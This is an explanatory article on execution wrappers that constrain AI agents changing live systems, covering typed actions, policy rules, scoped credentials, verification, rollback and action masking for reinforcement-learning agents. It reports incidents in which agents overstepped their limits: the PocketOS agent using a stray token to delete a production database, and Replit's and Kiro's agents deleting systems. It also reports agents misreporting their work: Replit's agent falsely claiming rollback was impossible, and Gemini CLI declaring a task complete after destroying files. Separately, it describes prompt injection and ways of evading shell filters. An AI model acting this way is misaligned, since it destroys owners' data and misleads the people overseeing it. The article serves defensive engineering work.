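# Execution wrappers for AI agents that change live systems: constrained actions, verification and rollback

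## What does an execution wrapper do, and why are instructions to the model not enough?

An execution wrapper is ordinary, rule-following software that sits between an AI agent and a computer system, and only the wrapper has the means to change that system. An AI agent is a program that uses a machine-learning model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting on other software by, for example, editing files, querying databases or restarting servers. The wrapper matters most on a production system, which real users depend on, rather than on a test copy that its owners can break and rebuild. Maintenance and clean-up after an intrusion both require commands that delete, overwrite or shut things down, and a wrong command on a production system can affect customers within seconds.

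Every change passes through a loop of five steps.

1. **Propose.** The agent hands the wrapper a description of the change. Nothing has happened to the system yet.
2. **Check.** The wrapper compares the proposal with written rules and with what it can observe of the system, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person.
3. **Execute.** The wrapper runs the change itself, with credentials that the agent never holds.
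4. **Verify.** The wrapper tests the system after the change, whatever the agent's own account of the result may be.
5. **Keep or reverse.** If the tests pass, the change stays. If they fail, the wrapper returns the affected parts to their earlier state.

The literature has many names for parts of this machinery, including harness, guard, policy engine and policy enforcement point, and does not always use them consistently. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) summarises a scheme by Srinivasan in which a proposer, a verifier, a commit and a reject govern how a model's proposal becomes an action. The verifier in that scheme corresponds to the second step above, whereas verification in the five-step loop comes after the change. Ordinary IT practice has a similar approach. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends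 leaving planning and progress-tracking to agents and giving critical tasks, such as updating a database, to a script. The script uses specified credentials, runs known steps, records what it changed and writes an "undo file" with the original state.

Language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents pose different problems for a wrapper. A language-model agent writes commands as text and can write any command, including one that nobody foresaw, so the wrapper must first determine what the text would do. A reinforcement-learning agent can choose only from a set of actions its designers defined, such as isolating a machine, restoring one or doing nothing, and it learns which to choose by trial and error from numerical rewards. It can still choose a permitted action at the wrong time, such as restarting the only working server, and it usually has no prompt in which to forbid this.

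### What "deterministic" covers

Engineers call such a wrapper deterministic, and the word promises less than it seems to. It applies to the verdict alone: given the same proposed action, the same rules and the same observed state of the system, the wrapper returns the same answer. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running tool-using agents, writes the decision as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

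T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments to them, Σ the state of the running software and P the policy in force. PROMPT means a person has to confirm the action. If an agent proposes to restart server 2 while all three servers are healthy, the rules allow it, but if server 1 is down five minutes later, the rules no longer allow the same restart. The result changes because Σ has changed, even though the function is still deterministic.

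Even models configured for deterministic behaviour can vary from run to run, according to *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, and in an agent small differences can grow into different sequences of actions. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that the plan, the choice of tools, the order of steps and the pattern of retries may all change between runs with identical instructions, tools and data. In its experiments, a deterministic harness around the agents made the sequence of tool calls and the final output almost fully repeatable, but the wording of the plan, which the model wrote before execution began, still varied.

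Even when the wrapper is deterministic, the system it acts on may not be. A restart that took four seconds yesterday may hang today, and the state that the wrapper observed may have changed by the time the command runs. A deterministic wrapper with a bad rule also produces the same wrong result every time. But engineers can test the rules in advance, and they can replay a disputed decision and get the same result, which they cannot count on with a model.

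### Instructions and their limits

Writing rules into the prompt takes less effort than building a wrapper, but it only makes forbidden actions less likely. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an instruction never to send emails lowers the probability that the agent will try to send one, but doesn't block the email if it tries anyway. Training also reduces the risk without removing it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) credits training methods with a real reduction in how often models propose unauthorised actions, and treats them as a useful first filter. It still places the authoritative decision outside the model, because an agent's internal objective is not a reliable substitute for what its owner has authorised. The same argument applies to reinforcement-learning agents, since their objective is a reward that someone had to approximate.

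*AIRGuard* (2026) compared a security policy written into the prompt with the same policy applied by a separate layer that inspected each tool call before it took effect. Attacks on the agents succeeded 22% of the time with no added defence, 17% with the policy in the prompt and 4% with the separate layer. The layer also lowered the score for useful work from 86% to 75%, whereas the prompt left it unchanged, and it had an overdefense rate of 6%, meaning that it sometimes blocked harmless work. These attacks were deliberate, but agents can also break written rules with no attacker present, as happened in the best-known case of 2026.

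### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car-rental firms. It kept its production database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion of that database to 24 April 2026. A day later the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, set out the sequence:

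- The agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was at work on a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. It ran into a credential mismatch.
- It searched for an API token, a secret string that authorises requests to a provider, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains. The token also carried the right to delete storage.
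- The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Railway's interface asked for no confirmation. The whole thing took nine seconds.
- The volume belonged to production. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they disappeared with it, and the newest other copy that Crane could find was three months old.

On the Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were.

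Written rules were in place throughout. When asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an order never to guess and a ban on destructive git commands unless the user requests them. This "confession", which press coverage emphasized, is weak evidence about causes because a model generated it afterwards in reply to a question, and it is not a log of what led to the request. The quoted ban is more instructive because, read literally, it did not cover the deletion. Git is a version-control program, and the agent sent the deletion as a web request. The ban could have prevented it only if the model had extended the rule to a case that its author had not written down. Crane anticipates the objection that he should have used a better model, and writes that he was paying for the flagship. He concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

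Accounts of the incident differ on what the agent was told to do and how it got access. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources" on a system it had been given access to through an API key. Crane's post contains no such command. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, supports him, saying that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. These two first-hand accounts deserve more weight, particularly because Crane and Abdelwahab had every reason to contradict each other.

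Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, and a legal commentary on Mondaq repeated the claim. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide scope, the widest on offer, though he concedes that Railway's set-up page did not make the choice obvious. Each is partly right. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one environment within a project. They differ in what they can reach, but not in which operations they permit. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a thread dimau started on Railway's help forum, a customer asked for a read-only token, and the accepted answer was that none exists. A token limited to staging should have been unable to delete the production volume. But if the domains in question were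 production domains, the narrowest token that could do the job would presumably have been able to delete the volume too.

Crane began by restoring the three-month-old copy and rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. By 27 April Crane had announced that the data was recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Techzine's report that the recent months could not be fully recovered is therefore out of date. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the restoration took 30 minutes once he was in touch with Crane. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site.

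Railway's dashboard had long given customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older interface that the agent called did not delay deletions. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that the company delays the deletion of backups too and will review how customers choose a token's scope. However, Railway's *Backups* page still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

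Each link in this chain falls to a particular step of the loop:

| What happened | Step | What a wrapper would have done |
|---|---|---|
| The agent found a token and called Railway directly | Propose | Left the agent no usable token and no route to Railway, so that it could only submit a request |
| The written rules did not hold | Check | Applied the rule as code to every request, whatever the model made of the prompt |
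| A staging task reached a production volume | Check | Looked up which environment the volume belonged to, then refused the request or held it for a person |
| A token for domain work could delete storage | Execute | Used a credential of its own, with rights for the task in hand and no more |
| The production database vanished | Verify | Queried the database straight after the change and recorded a failure |
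| The backups sat on the same volume | Keep or reverse | Declined to start without a copy elsewhere, and restored from that copy |

The other rows depend on the first, because a check protects nothing if the agent can act without passing through it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* separates voluntary compliance, where the agent calls the policy engine and may skip the call, from enforced compliance, where no action can run without it. Railway had in effect put a good safeguard on one route and left another unprotected. Agent software does offer places to put an enforced check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that fires before every tool call and blocks it until a decision comes back, and lists Cursor among the products that have one for shell commands. Such a hook would have fired on the PocketOS request, but it would have needed a rule that could recognise a deletion inside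 a line of text addressed to a web server.

### Why the agent's report cannot serve as verification

An incident at Replit, a company that sells an AI coding tool, bears on the fourth step. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted his production database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and the deletion happened during a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported. According to SaaStr, eleven separate warnings in capital letters had not prevented the deletion. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, had already described the rollback function as covering database changes. A company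 spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had hallucinated its answer, meaning that it had generated a false statement and presented it as fact.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he would have given up data that he could restore in full. An agent can also report success after destroying data. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a case involving Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent. Its command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. It "moved" a user's files there one by one, which destroyed them. It then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared that stage of the work complete.

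One remedy is to compare the agent's claims with a log of its actions. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a component that does this to find operations the model claims to have performed but that never took place. This would not have corrected the Replit agent, whose false statement was about what the system could do. The wrapper also has to test the system, because a log entry can show that a command ran without showing whether it achieved anything. The test has to be chosen carefully. After the PocketOS deletion, according to Abdelwahab, Railway's own dashboard made the backups look unavailable although the company could still restore the data.

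### The photo-service case

The running example is invented. A photo service runs on three servers, and its customers add pictures through an upload page. The page does not properly check the type of file it receives, and an attacker has used it to plant a web shell, a small script that sits in the upload folder among the photographs. Whenever the attacker requests the script's address, the server runs the script instead of sending it back as a file, and the script carries out any commands in the request.

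An agent reads the logs, finds the shell and proposes three actions: disable script execution in the upload folder, remove the shell and restart the servers. The plan is sensible, but it could go wrong in several ways. The attacker may have left a second way in. Disabling script execution may break the service if it depends on a legitimate script in the same folder, perhaps one that makes thumbnails. Restarting all three servers at once would take the site down, and removing the shell destroys evidence unless someone has kept a copy. The agent might still report "threat removed, service healthy" in any of these cases.

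In this example, the agent may read logs and configuration files, but only the wrapper holds credentials that can change anything on the three servers. If the agent is built on a language model, its proposal may well be a few lines of shell commands. If the path in a delete command stopped one folder too early, the command would delete the customers' photographs along with the shell.

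## How is a language-model agent kept to a fixed set of actions?

The wrapper can keep a misdirected delete command off the photo servers in two ways. It can read every command the agent writes and try to recognise the dangerous ones, or it can accept only typed actions instead of commands. The agent chooses a typed action from a fixed list and fills in named parameters, whose permitted values engineers have defined in advance. Recent designs mostly use typed actions, but they add further safeguards because a well-formed action can still be the wrong thing to do.

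### Why filtering shell text is weaker

A shell, the program that interprets text commands on a server, accepts many ways of writing the same instruction. If a filter blocks `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder and its contents, the agent can get the same result with `find -delete`, one line of Python, or an encoded command that it decodes at run time. The path may also pass through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, so that the command deletes something other than what its text names. Whoever writes the filter has to anticipate all of these cases.

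An attacker may also look for these gaps. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a design for controlling agents that manage infrastructure, describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the tickets, logs or tool responses that an agent reads. The photo-service attacker chose the names of the uploaded files, which appear in the logs, so those names could carry such instructions.

Even without an attacker, a rule over shell text is harder to write than one over typed tools. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for agents, gives one rule in both forms. The rule forbids uploading any file that the agent copied from a listed server and has not rewritten since. If the agent has typed tools for copying and writing files, the engine receives each copy labelled as a copy and the rule is exact, but if the agent has a general shell tool, the engine receives only command strings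 and the rule approximates the same intent.

An allowlist is a list of the actions that may run; everything else is refused. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the resulting guarantee as a theorem. Suppose there is a finite set of actions, and a function returns "allow" or "deny" for an action given its parameters and context. If the function is deterministic, contains no language model and checks every action before it runs, then no sequence of model outputs can cause an action that is outside the set or that the function denies.

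The theorem follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so the practical work is making them true. It also doesn't establish that an allowed action is wise. If 𝒜 includes a `run_command` action that accepts any text, the theorem still holds but gives no protection.

An agent restricted to an allowlist cannot run a fix that nobody foresaw. If the photo-service attacker has also left a scheduled task that restores the web shell every hour, and the list has no action for removing scheduled tasks, the agent can report the task but not remove it. A person has to remove it, or an engineer has to write and test a new action while the intrusion continues. Agents used for attacks have a similar limit. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) finds that constrained action spaces make specialised agents more efficient, but largely within narrow classes of task.

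### Parsing the proposal and limiting its parameters

For the photo service, the list might contain an action called `contain_web_shell`. The agent's plan then looks like this:

```
action:          contain_web_shell
environment:     production
folder:          /srv/photos/uploads
file:            /srv/photos/uploads/beach-0417.php
file_sha256:     7c1e... (shortened)
config_version:  41
restart:         [photo-1, photo-2, photo-3]
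restart_at_once: 1
```

The SHA-256 value is a fingerprint of the file's content, and the configuration version is the one the agent read before planning. None of the lines is a command. The wrapper's own code, which engineers have tested, copies the shell to an evidence store, disables script execution in the folder, moves the shell out and restarts the servers one at a time. The rules below accept this version of the proposal.

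The wrapper first parses each proposal and rejects any that has a missing field, an unknown action or text where a number belongs. It also rejects parameters that the model has made up. Huk's *The Missing Layer in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that adds `force_execution=True` to a request. Some model providers also enforce the format themselves. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists Anthropic's strict tool use, which checks tool inputs on the company's servers against a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields that a message must contain.

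The wrapper's owner has to control the list of allowed actions. Agents often discover tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting them to outside services, and a malicious service can hide instructions in its tool's description. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites tests of seven prominent programs that use the protocol. Most of them had no static validation against this attack.

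A parser accepts any action in the correct format, so parameter limits are needed to restrict the values an action can contain. Huk, who built a trading system, describes an agent that misreads a decimal separator and turns an order for 15.5 units of the cryptocurrency ether into one for 15,500, worth about $40 million. The order parses because 15,500 is a valid number, but a $50,000 limit in a contract file that the agent cannot edit blocks it. A mistaken order for 1.55 units would pass because it is under the limit.

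Limits matter for security too, because the wrapper inserts the agent's values into real commands. In the alert-response system of *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the model names an intent, such as blocking an address, and supplies the address. The address is the only part of the final command that an attacker could influence, so the software first checks it against a strict pattern for internet addresses, which prevents anyone from adding a second command. But the address of the company's own payment provider also fits the pattern, and only a list of protected addresses would keep the agent from blocking it.

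Now suppose the agent leaves off the file name:

`file: /srv/photos/uploads`

The wrapper refuses this version under a parameter rule: *once any symbolic links are resolved, `file` must be one ordinary file inside `folder`.* As a shell command, the same mistake would have destroyed the customers' photographs. The rule would not help if the agent named the legitimate thumbnail script, which is also one ordinary file inside the folder.

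### Policy rules over action, target and environment

Unlike a parameter limit, which constrains a single value, a policy rule relates several values. *Beyond Training* defines this layer as a declarative policy that specifies which actions an agent may take, under what conditions and with what arguments. A program evaluates the rules, which are stored in a file.

In the photo-service case, `restart_at_once` may be any number from 1 to 3, because restarting everything together is quick and harmless in a test environment. The agent, in a hurry to remove the attacker, proposes:

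`restart_at_once: 3`

The wrapper refuses this version because a policy rule lets a plan take at most one photo server out of service at a time in production. Each parameter is valid on its own, but the rule does not allow a full restart in production.

Rules can also sort actions by how hard they are to undo. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, divides permitted fixes into a low-risk set, whose actions have a well-tested rollback, and a high-risk set, which includes changes to a database's structure and permanent configuration edits. The survey scores an agent's plan with a weighted sum of losses but keeps the policy gate out of that sum, so speed or low cost cannot offset a failure at the gate.

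The main weakness of this layer is that it can miss harmful sequences of actions that are each allowed on their own. Open Policy Agent and Amazon's Cedar, two widely used policy engines, decide each request independently. Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that an agent could read a confidential file and later send a message outside the company, with each step passing on its own. Three proposals to restart one photo server each would also pass if they arrived within the same second. The wrapper therefore has to count restarts in progress and include the count in the state used to evaluate the rules. Tallam's prototype makes such decisions in microseconds, but the full architecture has not yet been tested with live agents.

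The rules may also contradict one another or leave cases uncovered. *ActGov* (2026) uses a language model to draft rules before deployment, then checks them with Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. If Z3 finds a counterexample, which shows a gap or a conflict, the system revises the rules. Z3 checks only what the formulas express, so a consistent set of rules can still allow the agent to break the photo service if nobody has specified that the service needs a script in its upload folder.

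An agent can also misuse an approval. *KedgeFlow* describes an agent that has permission to drain a test node (take the machine out of active service) but presents that permission to drain a production database node. Approval therefore has to cover the exact parameters. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) proposes turning the agent's proposal into a typed contract, computing a digest of the supporting evidence, and issuing a certificate on approval, which a separate broker then acts on. If the certificate covers the whole contract, it is not valid for a different target.

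### Preconditions and changes after the check

The wrapper can check some facts only on the live system. Before the photo-service plan runs, it confirms that all three servers are healthy, the suspicious file still has the stated fingerprint, and the configuration is still at version 41. These preconditions stop plans based on outdated or invented facts.

Checks made before an action cannot stop a change that happens a moment later. Security engineers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for language-model agents as the gap between a step that reads some state and a later step that assumes the state has not changed. Its benchmark has 66 tasks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* reports that rewriting prompts, monitoring state and merging tools together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to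 8%.

Agents are slow, which lengthens the gap between reading the state and acting on it. Suppose other people change the photo servers at random times, once an hour on average. The chance of at least one change during a gap of t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/3600). If an agent thinks for a minute between reading and acting, the chance is about 1.7%. If the wrapper reads the state again a tenth of a second before it acts, the chance falls to about 0.003%.

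Where the target supports it, a version check can completely close the gap between checking the configuration and changing it. Each change to the configuration increases its version number, and the wrapper's request specifies that the write should happen only if the version is still, for example, 41. The target compares the version and writes the change as one indivisible operation. If a colleague has saved version 42 in the meantime, the write fails and the agent has to plan again.

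Version checks can reject safe actions, because many changes have nothing to do with the agent's plan. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data snapshot that an agent is trying to promote to active use. An audit note and a failed validation both raise the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation makes promotion unsafe. A version check rejects the promotion in both cases. A predicate check, which tests at the moment of the write whether the snapshot is still eligible, rejects it only after the failed validation. Predicate checks waste less work but depend on someone having listed every fact that matters, whereas version checks also catch changes that nobody thought of.

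Huk allows a set amount of drift in values that change constantly. His sample configuration aborts a trade if, since the agent's snapshot, the price has moved by more than 2%, the volume has changed by more than 15%, or the position has changed at all. It also discards any snapshot older than 30 seconds.

The wrapper can instead take a lock, which keeps others from changing the configuration until the plan has finished. Other work then has to wait, and the lock needs an expiry time in case the wrapper crashes while holding it. Many locks stop only the programs that check for them, so an engineer who logs in to server 2 may edit a file by hand without noticing the lock. A lock also can't prevent server 1 from failing while server 2 restarts, so the wrapper in the photo-service case checks the servers' health again before each restart.

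### The dry run

A dry run simulates the change and reports what it would alter. The photo-service wrapper has the web server test the new configuration without loading it, and lists the files that the plan would move. The list should contain one file, so if it contains 40,000, there is an error in the plan or in the wrapper's own code, which the earlier layers do not check.

The report is only as accurate as the simulation. Ansible, a common program for configuring servers, has a check mode that generally skips raw shell commands because it cannot predict their effects. This is another reason to prefer typed actions. A configuration test can confirm that the new file is valid without showing that customers will lose their thumbnails. Many outside services, such as payment systems, may offer no simulation, or only a test copy with different data.

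### Execution with borrowed credentials

The wrapper now obtains a credential for this one plan. In the photo-service case, the credential covers three named servers and expires after ten minutes. The wrapper never shows the credential to the model, so the model cannot print it in a log, or save it and use it elsewhere as the PocketOS agent did with the token it found. STRATUS, a multi-agent system for repairing cloud services, takes a related approach by assigning reading and writing to separate agents.

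An incident at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows what can happen when an agent isn't limited to a fixed set of actions. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment, and a customer-facing system was down for 13 hours.

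Amazon attributes the event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, rather than AI. It says the event affected only its cost-analysis service in one of two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators, with the same permissions. The two accounts disagree about blame, but in both, the agent could do more than its task required. A narrower credential might well have prevented the deletion.

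A narrow credential still permits a badly timed restart, and *KedgeFlow* describes two further problems. If two tasks present the same permission at the same moment, both succeed unless the gateways share a record of its use. And if a request times out, the agent cannot know whether the change took effect, so trying again may make the change twice.

Huk's remedy for repeated requests is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same whenever the software repeats the same decision:

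IdempotencyKey = SHA256(DFID + StepID + CanonicalParams)

DFID identifies the decision, StepID identifies the step within it, and CanonicalParams is a sorted list of the parameters. Huk deliberately leaves the state of the world out of the formula. If the key included the market price, a retry ten seconds later would get a new key, and the software would treat it as a new order. The key can show that the wrapper has already sent a request, but not whether the request worked, so after a timeout the wrapper has to query the target before it repeats the step or marks it as done.

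### Limits that still hold when a rule is wrong

Limits on the number and rate of changes restrict how often bad actions can happen when other controls fail to stop them. The system in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* has a ceiling on actions per cycle and a waiting period for each pair of rule and target. A waiting period for each photo server would not prevent the agent from restarting all three at once, since each is a different target. Preventing that requires a limit across the whole group. Rate limits also don't stop the first wrong action, and they may slow a correct response when an attacker is spreading to fifty machines.

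The operating system provides the last layer of restriction. It can run the wrapper's worker process under an account that may write only to certain folders and connect only to certain addresses, and it enforces these limits even if the wrapper's code has a bug. It can also confine the agent's own process so that its only network route is to the wrapper. In the photo-service case, the worker has no access to the customer database, so no error in `contain_web_shell` can damage that database.

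The photographs are harder to protect because, on Linux, the right to remove a file normally comes from permission to write to its folder. A process that can remove the web shell can usually remove every photograph beside it, so the parameter rule and the dry run have to prevent that. Confinement also depends on the operating system. Containers, a popular way to isolate programs, share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw in that core may let a program escape.

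All these layers increase latency and reduce throughput. Huk accepts this, arguing that a 200-millisecond check is a minor delay compared with a duplicated $50,000 order, but he considers the overhead unjustified for an agent that summarises documents.

### PocketAgents: a typed boundary under attack

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026), in *PocketAgents*, tested the typed part of this arrangement on simulated break-ins. Each of their defensive agents consists of three files:

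- The **manifest** sets out what triggers the agent, which actions it may request, which fields its report must contain and how many queries it may make.
- The **prompt** gives the procedure for the investigation.
- The **context file** describes the network, including trusted address ranges and the role of each machine.

The agent has no shell. It queries recorded network and system activity through a read-only interface and ends with a typed report that includes a yes-or-no field for whether it has confirmed an attack. Shared software then applies three checks: the report must have the required format, the manifest must list the requested action, and every target must appear in the records that the agent retrieved. The prototype enforced the first two checks before it acted but ran the third only after each run, so in these trials the third check could not have stopped a mistaken block.

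The attack imitated DarkSide, the ransomware campaign that hit Colonial Pipeline in 2021, on a small simulated company network. One agent looked for command-and-control traffic, in which an infected machine contacts the attacker's server, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. Both could request the same single action, a block on a network endpoint. Barbieri and colleagues planned 36 runs with six models, but the providers of three models rejected the requests before any investigation began, because of outdated model names or an unsupported setting. That left 18 trials:

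| Model | Validated block | Schema rejection | Valid decision not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| claude-3.5-haiku | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 13 | 4 | 1 |

In the 13 trials with a block, the attack stayed on one machine and no files left the network. The block came between 26 and 76 seconds after the first prompt. In the other five trials, the attacker infected seven machines and took four files.

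All four schema rejections came from the agent that looked for stolen data, which had to connect the volume, direction and protocol of a transfer before it could report. In three of them, gpt-4o-mini wrote an analysis in prose and never produced a report. In the fourth, Claude-3.5-haiku produced eight well-formed reports but left the report out of its final answer. The software rejected that run because an earlier report may rest on evidence that the agent has since discarded. The reasoning is sound, but refusing an action is not always as safe as it is with a database migration, where the database stays as it was. When a wrapper refuses a malformed command to block an attacker, the attack can continue.

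The command-and-control agent's decision not to act was valid only in form. During the attack, it submitted a correctly formatted report saying that it had not confirmed malware.

All 13 blocks that went through hit the endpoint that the attacker controlled. In one trial, a single address carried both harmless monitoring traffic on port 9200 and the attacker's signals on port 8888. The agent identified the malicious traffic by its process and port, and the software blocked only that endpoint. A fixed rule for the whole address would have either cut off the monitoring or missed the attack.

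Every trial contained an attack, so the results cannot show how often the agents would block innocent traffic. The trials did not include prompt injection, although the agents read records that an attacker can influence. Barbieri and colleagues did not run the same models without the typed format, so they cannot show that the format improves decisions. They ran one scenario three times for each combination of agent and model, with one prompt per agent. No agent requested an action outside its manifest, so the trials did not test whether the allowlist would refuse one.

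### Intuit's recovery assistant

Intuit, the company behind TurboTax and QuickBooks, uses a similar separation on its production systems. When a data-centre region fails, its engineers move the affected services to a healthy region, a procedure called failover. A conventional program, the Ecosystem Wide Orchestrator Kit (EWOK), carries out the steps. It adds capacity in the healthy region, promotes the copy of the database there, prepares the cache and redirects traffic. Intuit later added an agent on top of EWOK, and had been using it for eight months when engineers from AWS and Intuit described it in a post.

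An engineer types "Failover payments-gateway in production". The model chooses a "skill", the company's term for a typed action with instructions attached, and fills in the service and environment. Ordinary code then calls EWOK, which checks that the service is ready to move, looks for a freeze on changes, opens a formal change record and runs the failover. The model has no credentials and no network path to EWOK. The code also checks each argument against a list of known services and regions. This prevents an injected instruction from using a target that does not exist, but the instruction could still target a real service that is working normally.

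Several mechanisms limit repeated actions. Each service has its own queue, which removes duplicate requests, and a waiting period between failovers. A circuit breaker blocks rapid successive requests, and the agent's loop ends with an error if it reaches its step limit.

The sample code, which Intuit presents as illustrative, is looser than this description in one respect. The skill lists three operations, but its schema defines the operation field as plain text and lists the three only in a description for the model. The published schema would therefore accept a fourth operation, and the code behind the schema would have to reject it.

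EWOK also relies on both enforcement and instruction to handle a change freeze. It blocks a failover during a freeze unless the request includes an incident number or an emergency justification of 24 to 100 characters. In the excerpt, the instruction to ask the engineer for that value is in the prompt, and a model that ignored it could write a plausible justification itself. Intuit says that overriding a freeze requires explicit human approval, but this protects the system only if the approval is collected outside the model.

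According to the post, EWOK cut recovery from several hours to about 20 minutes for supported workloads, but that gain comes from the conventional program underneath the agent. The post describes how the agent changed the way engineers work, but doesn't report how many failovers the agent ran, how many it got wrong or how many were refused.

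## How is a reinforcement-learning agent's choice of action constrained?

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, so its wrapper has no text to parse. The wrapper mainly controls which of those actions are available at a given moment.

Suppose such an agent guards the photo service and has three actions: restart all three servers at once, isolate the infected server, or wait. A neural network, called the policy, reads the state of the system and gives each action a score, l. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

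p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

The agent then picks an action at random according to these probabilities. If the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the agent restarts everything half the time. During training, the learning algorithm raises an action's score when the action brings more reward than expected and lowers it when the action brings less.

### Why a penalty is not a limit

Designers can subtract points whenever the agent restarts everything. This makes the restart less likely, but any finite score still gives it a probability above zero, and the agent normally has to receive the penalty before it can learn to avoid the restart. The agent will also still restart everything if the expected gain is larger than the penalty.

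CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in simulated network defence, shows how this works. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, give the defending agent's reward at each step as:

R = −0.1(hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" count the machines that the attacker fully controls, and "impact" is 1 if the attacker disrupts the main operational server. "Restore" is 1 if the defender resets a machine, which interrupts its users. One reset carries the same penalty as leaving a server under the attacker's control for one step, so it raises the total reward if it keeps the attacker out of the server for two steps or more. This design is sensible if resets are merely disruptive, but wrong for a machine that nobody may reset because it holds the only copy of some data.

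Even with a very large penalty, an agent learns a constraint slowly. In *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023), the defender had to keep 60% of a simulated network available and lost 5,000 points if it failed. A defender that acted at random broke this rule after about 140 steps. Trained defenders needed at least 300,000 training steps before they consistently followed it.

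A penalty can also deter an agent from actions it needs. In the same work, an attacking agent lost one point for each invalid action, such as connecting to a machine with the wrong credentials. It stopped using the "connect" action altogether, although this was its only way to take over another machine, and it scored 0. It scored 283 with no penalty and 359 when invalid actions earned exactly zero.

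### Action masking

An action mask sets the probability of a barred action to zero and rescales the others. If m_i is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a barred one, the new probabilities are:

p′_i = m_i p_i / Σ_j m_j p_j

When the wrapper bars the full restart, that action's probability drops from 0.5 to 0. The other two probabilities are divided by their sum, 0.5, so that they add up to 1. Isolating the server gets 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, and waiting gets 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The mask depends on the current state, so the same rule could leave the full restart available on a test copy of the photo service.

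Programmers usually bar an action by changing its score before softmax converts the scores to probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes replacing the score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which makes the action's probability virtually zero. If every action is barred, however, all the scores are equal, and softmax spreads the probability evenly over actions that should not run. The list therefore needs at least one action that is always permitted, such as waiting or calling a person.

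Huang and Ontañón compared masking invalid actions with penalizing them in a simple strategy game where agents gather resources. Agents trained with masking averaged 40 points on all four map sizes. Agents trained with penalties matched that on the smallest map when the penalty was well chosen, but never averaged more than one point on the three larger maps. Most of the agents that lost points for invalid choices learned to stop making them, but they still rarely found an action that earned points. Agents with a penalty of zero were still choosing invalid units at nearly every step when training ended.

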